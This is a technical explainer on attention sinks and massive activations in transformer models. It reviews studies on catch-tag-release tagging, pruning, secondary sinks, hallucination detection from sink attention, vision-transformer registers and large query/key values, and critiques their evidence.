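LLaMA2-7B has only two attention blocks before the step-up block, so the copying hypothesis could apply in few layers. If a text begins "Alice moved to Rome", those layers could copy "Alice" into the representation of "moved", and later tokens could then get the name from there. If a BOS token comes first, "Alice" is an ordinary token and doesn't need to be copied this way.

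Chen and colleagues replaced the keys and values of massive tokens with averages, and LLaMA2-7B predicted text almost as well as before. This gives the hypothesis some indirect support, because it suggests that later tokens don't need much word-specific information from massive tokens. But perplexity is averaged over many positions, so losing access to one word would hardly affect it.

A more direct test would be to ask the model questions about an ordinary first word while replacing that word's value vectors with averages, either only in the blocks after the step-up block or only in the blocks before it. If the model copies the word's meaning early, it should still answer correctly in the first case and fail in the second.

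### Catch, tag and release

For sinks later in a text, *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes a "catch, tag, release" mechanism, named after a method for tracking fish. A sink catches a series of tokens by drawing their attention. The attention block tags them by adding the sink's value vector to each, then releases them into the hidden state. Deeper layers can then find these tokens by their shared tag.

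A small task illustrates the mechanism. Each sequence contains numbers and one separator, whose position varies, and the model must average the numbers after it. The model has two attention layers and two channels, one for a number and one for a tag. A number x starts as (x, −1) and the separator as (0, −s), where s is large.

In the first layer, the attention score of two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. It is s between a number and the separator, but only xx′ + 1 between two numbers x and x′. Every number after the separator therefore attends almost entirely to the separator. The value matrix sets the first channel to zero and reverses the sign of the second, so the separator's value vector is (0, s). With s = 10, a sequence of five tokens changes as follows.

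| Token | Before the first layer | Added by attention | After the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.4, −1) | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| 0.2 | (0.2, −1) | (0, 1) | (0.2, 0) |
| Separator | (0, −10) | (0, 10) | (0, 0) |
| 0.3 | (0.3, −1) | (0, 9.996) | (0.3, 8.996) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, −1) | (0, 9.995) | (0.5, 8.995) |

Only the two numbers after the separator now have a large second entry. In the second layer, the last token attends to tokens whose second entry is large, so 0.3 and 0.5 get almost equal weight. The output is 0.399, close to the correct average of 0.4, and the error approaches zero as s grows.

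The separator's value vector is (0, 10) in every sequence, so the useful information is which tokens received it. But this vector is ten times as long as the numbers' value vectors, while the first token in a language model's input typically has an unusually short value vector.

Zhang and colleagues prove that one choice of weights solves the averaging task. They describe this as proof that averaging requires the mechanism, but the theorem doesn't exclude other solutions. The September 2025 revision, *Attention Sinks: A 'Catch, Tag, Release' Mechanism for Embeddings*, makes the more careful claim that the mechanism can solve a minimal problem and emerges when a model is trained on that problem.

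### Tags in Phi-3 Medium

Zhang and colleagues looked for tags in Phi-3 Medium, an open model from Microsoft. In head 6 of layer 3, two tokens in their prompt act as sinks for the tokens that follow. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the head's outputs varied most, then colored each token by its position along the top two or three. Tokens that attended to the first sink had a different color from tokens that attended to the second.

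The same analysis of the input to the feed-forward block in layer 17 gave a similar grouping, except that the tokens of the second sink appeared in two colors, brown and yellow. An appendix adds other prompts, including some that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

The grouping in layer 3 is close to automatic. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one of two sinks, its output is nearly one of two value vectors, and the outputs will form two groups unless those vectors are identical. The plot shows that they differ, but it can't show by how much, because the colors always stretch to fill the available range. For two value vectors of equal length, the difference depends on their cosine similarity:

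| Cosine similarity | Difference relative to their length |
|---|---|
| 0 | 141% |
| 0.75 | 71% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.9999 | 1.4% |

Two sinks with a similarity of 0.75, like those in the multimodal models mentioned earlier, could leave clearly different tags. The massive tokens of LLaMA2-7B have nearly identical inputs to the value matrix, so their tags would be hard to tell apart unless that matrix amplifies the difference.

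Zhang and colleagues interpret the grouping in layer 17 as evidence that the model has used the tags. But a hidden state keeps whatever a block adds until another block cancels it, so a tag could persist even if the model never used it. The two groups also come from different parts of the text, because no token can attend to a sink that follows it, so they may also differ in topic or position. One could separate these explanations by removing the tag from the hidden state after layer 3 and checking whether the groups merge.

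### A causal test through pruning

Zhang and colleagues did test the mechanism by intervention, though indirectly. Pruning shrinks a model by setting many of its weights to zero. A method called OATS, which two of them developed, approximates each weight matrix as the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank matrix:

$$W \approx S_{\text{sparse}} + U V^\top$$

Here U and V are thin matrices whose product captures a few dominant directions. Phi-3 Medium's sinks in head 6 of layer 2 remained after 50 percent compression with OATS, but disappeared when the researchers deleted the low-rank part of that layer's query, key and value matrices. Pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT, which don't preserve a low-rank part, also removed some of the sinks in head 16 of layer 36.

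Zhang and colleagues then compared the three compressed models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, the models performed similarly. With more examples, the OATS model did better than the other two, and the SparseGPT model didn't improve. They conclude that tags help a model distinguish the examples from one another.

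The similar scores without examples make it less likely that OATS simply preserves more general ability. But pruning changes weights throughout the model, and the low-rank parts may support other functions that learning from examples requires, such as copying patterns. The experiment links low-rank structure to both sinks and learning from examples, but doesn't show that learning from examples depends on sinks. Deleting the low-rank part of one layer needs a control that deletes an equally large part of the sparse matrix.

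### What a probe can find in a tag

In the revised version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that tags carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. They also extend the findings to reasoning models, where tagging involves more heads and explains more of the variation in hidden states, and to models that normalize queries and keys, where sinks are just as common.

The first token's value vector can't carry information about whether a statement is true, because it doesn't depend on any later token. Either a later sink's value vector differs between true and false statements, or the amount of attention tokens give a sink does. Only the first possibility would contradict the claim that a sink's value vector is constant. A researcher could distinguish the two by training one probe on the sink's value vector alone and another on the attention weights alone.

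A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. If the truth of a statement is just as easy to predict from ordinary tokens nearby, the tag may only repeat information they already carry. Removing or swapping tags would then have little effect on the model's answers.

### Are the tagging sinks massive?

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that earlier accounts, including the fixed-bias account, correctly describe the sink at the first token, while their own describes later sinks that depend on the text.

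In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop in the text is a sink whose position varies, but its normalized hidden state is almost identical to that of the starting token. It therefore belongs with the first token, even though it comes later. It may be better to classify sinks by whether they have massive activations than by whether they come first, because massive activations make the value vector nearly constant.

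It is unclear whether the sinks in Phi-3 Medium have massive activations. Zhang and colleagues describe "outlier features" and don't apply the criterion for massive activations. Layers 2 and 3 may also be too early, since massive activations form between layers 2 and 7 in the models Shi and colleagues examined. In the proposed mechanism, the sink's outlier spreads to all the tokens whose attention it captures, whereas massive activations stay at a few tokens.

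Some sinks that form later in the network fall between these cases. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), by Wong, Zhang and colleagues, studies them in eleven model families. Earlier work had found sinks that resemble the BOS token in emerging at the same layer, persisting through the network and drawing much attention. The secondary sinks arise mainly in middle layers, last for a varying number of layers and draw less attention.

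Certain feed-forward blocks in the middle layers create these secondary sinks by mapping a token to a vector that points in the same direction as the primary sink in that layer. Tokens with longer vectors draw more attention and remain sinks for more layers.

A likely reason is that normalization preserves the relative sizes of the added vector and the token's previous hidden state. If the two are perpendicular and equally long, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the sink direction. If the added vector is ten times as long, the similarity is 0.995, and the token's own content makes up about 10 percent of the normalized vector's length, compared with 0.4 percent in the earlier example of a massive token. A secondary sink could therefore pass on more of its own content than a massive token can.

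Secondary sinks may also matter for the fixed-bias account. Wong and colleagues found that the primary sink weakens in the middle layers, where secondary sinks emerge. As attention moves between the two kinds of sink, their combined update could stay nearly constant if their value vectors are similar, but would change otherwise.

### Punctuation as a store of context

A full stop is well placed to summarize a sentence because it can attend to every word in it. Mingjie Sun and colleagues suggest that a model loses little by storing a bias in delimiters, because they have little meaning. The two ideas may be compatible, since a delimiter with little meaning of its own can still take in meaning from its context.

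Massive activations would make it hard for other tokens to use a summary of the context stored in a massive token. In LLaMA2-7B, two attention blocks can add context to the first full stop before its activations become massive. Later blocks can add more, but normalization scales down most of the stored context before other tokens can attend to it. The feed-forward block of layer 31 removes the massive activations, so only the attention block of layer 32 could read the summary at full strength.

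The full stop can't process the context much either. Its normalized hidden state is nearly constant throughout the plateau, so its queries and the outputs of its feed-forward blocks are too. How it attends to earlier tokens therefore hardly depends on the information it has already collected.

Other full stops don't have this limitation. LLaMA2-7B develops massive activations only at the first full stop or line break, so in a text with 50 full stops, at least 49 are ordinary tokens. Evidence that punctuation stores summaries could therefore reveal almost nothing about massive tokens, unless researchers check each token against the criterion for massive activations and report results for massive and ordinary tokens separately.

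The replacement experiment by Chen and colleagues covers every massive token, including delimiters. It did almost no harm to LLaMA2-7B, so the model doesn't seem to need a summary from its one massive delimiter. It harmed Mistral-7B-v0.3 slightly more, perhaps because that model's more numerous massive tokens pass on a little context, or because the experiment averaged over tokens that have several different typical vectors.

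### Attention to sinks as a sign of hallucination

Attention to a sink can be informative even if the sink's value vector isn't. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this attention to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model generates.

For each head, the method averages the attention that each position receives, sorts these averages, called sink scores, and keeps the k highest. The scores kept from all heads and layers form one vector, which would have 5,120 entries for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and k = 5. A classifier trained on labeled examples then uses this vector to separate hallucinated from correct outputs. Sorting removes the information about which token received each score, so the classifier can't rely on particular words.

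The paper reports better detection than earlier methods on several common datasets and models. Its classifier takes only attention weights as input, yet it relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors. Massive tokens usually have short value vectors, so the most informative sinks are probably not massive tokens. This fits the idea that a sink needs a long value vector to mark other tokens effectively.

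The finding is still a correlation. A model's attention may shift for many reasons when it hallucinates, and a classifier can use that shift to detect the hallucination even if the sink's value update doesn't contribute to the error.

### Registers in vision models

Vision transformers provide a direct test of whether a sink stores information. Darcet and colleagues introduced register tokens on the hypothesis that they collect information about the image as a whole. When Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced the registers with averages, as mentioned earlier, they removed any such information, yet ImageNet accuracy hardly changed:

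| Model | Original | Registers replaced by averages |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| ViT-B | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| ViT-L | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| ViT-G | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The changes go in both directions, so they look like noise. A classifier evidently doesn't need what the registers store about a particular image.

But a classification score can miss other uses of the registers. These models have a separate summary token that can gather information directly from the image patches, so the registers may hold a second copy. ImageNet classification also only tests whether a model can identify an image's category. Outlining objects and estimating distances depend on the features of individual patches, which could get worse even if classification doesn't. A probe might still find information about the whole image in the registers, because a model can store information that a task doesn't require.

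Patches can still differ in how much they attend to the registers, so a constant register could also tag some patches, such as those showing background.

### Large values in queries and keys

Large numbers also occur inside attention heads, and their similar name invites confusion. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, study unusually large entries in queries and keys, which they didn't find in value vectors. For channel d of the queries in head h, they calculate its overall size across all tokens s of a text:

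$$M_{h,d} = \sqrt{\sum_s Q_{s,h,d}^2}$$

They call this a massive value if it exceeds five times the average over the head's channels, and they treat keys the same way. Massive values differ substantially from massive activations.

| | Massive activations | Massive values in queries and keys |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Hidden state | Queries and keys inside a head |
| What is large | One number at one token | One channel across the whole text |
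| Threshold | Above 100 and about 1,000 times the median | Five times the head's average |
| First appearance | Usually after a few layers | In the first layers |
| GPT-2 and OPT | Present | Absent |

Jin and colleagues attribute massive values to the rotation of queries and keys by token position, a method GPT-2 and OPT don't use. Massive values also occur at similar channel indices in different heads, although each head computes its attention separately.

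To test what the largest query and key entries do, the researchers replaced the largest entry of each query and key with an average while the model read the prompt, but not while it processed newly generated tokens. The table shows accuracy before and after this change. GSM8K, the passkey test (finding a string of characters hidden in 1,024 tokens of text) and IMDB (judging film reviews) require information from the prompt, while the questions about cities and art require knowledge from training.

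| Model | GSM8K | Passkey | IMDB | Cities | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 81.3 → 15.1 | 100 → 0 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 99.7 → 76.4 | 84.0 → 68.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 76.9 → 4.0 | 100 → 0 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 93.5 → 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.6 → 16.1 | 100 → 0 | 96.8 → 6.5 | 97.7 → 81.5 | 96.0 → 69.5 |

Replacing the smallest entries instead changed most scores by about a point or less. Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values matter mainly for understanding the context and much less for recalling knowledge from training.

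The contrast is real, but scores on the second type of task also fall by up to 30 points. The IMDB scores are far below the 50 percent expected from guessing whether a review is positive or negative, so the models must often have failed to give a usable answer. On the same reviews, Llama3-8B's perplexity rose to about 80 and its output became very repetitive. Some of the damage therefore reflects a general breakdown in text generation. Replacing the smallest entries is also a weak control, because it presumably changes the queries and keys far less.

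Massive values don't occur in value vectors, so studying them can't reveal what a massive token passes on, but they could affect its attention weight. Chen and colleagues found that slowly rotating channels contribute most to the massive token's attention score. If massive values lie in these channels, replacing those values would also weaken the sink, which could cause some of the damage.
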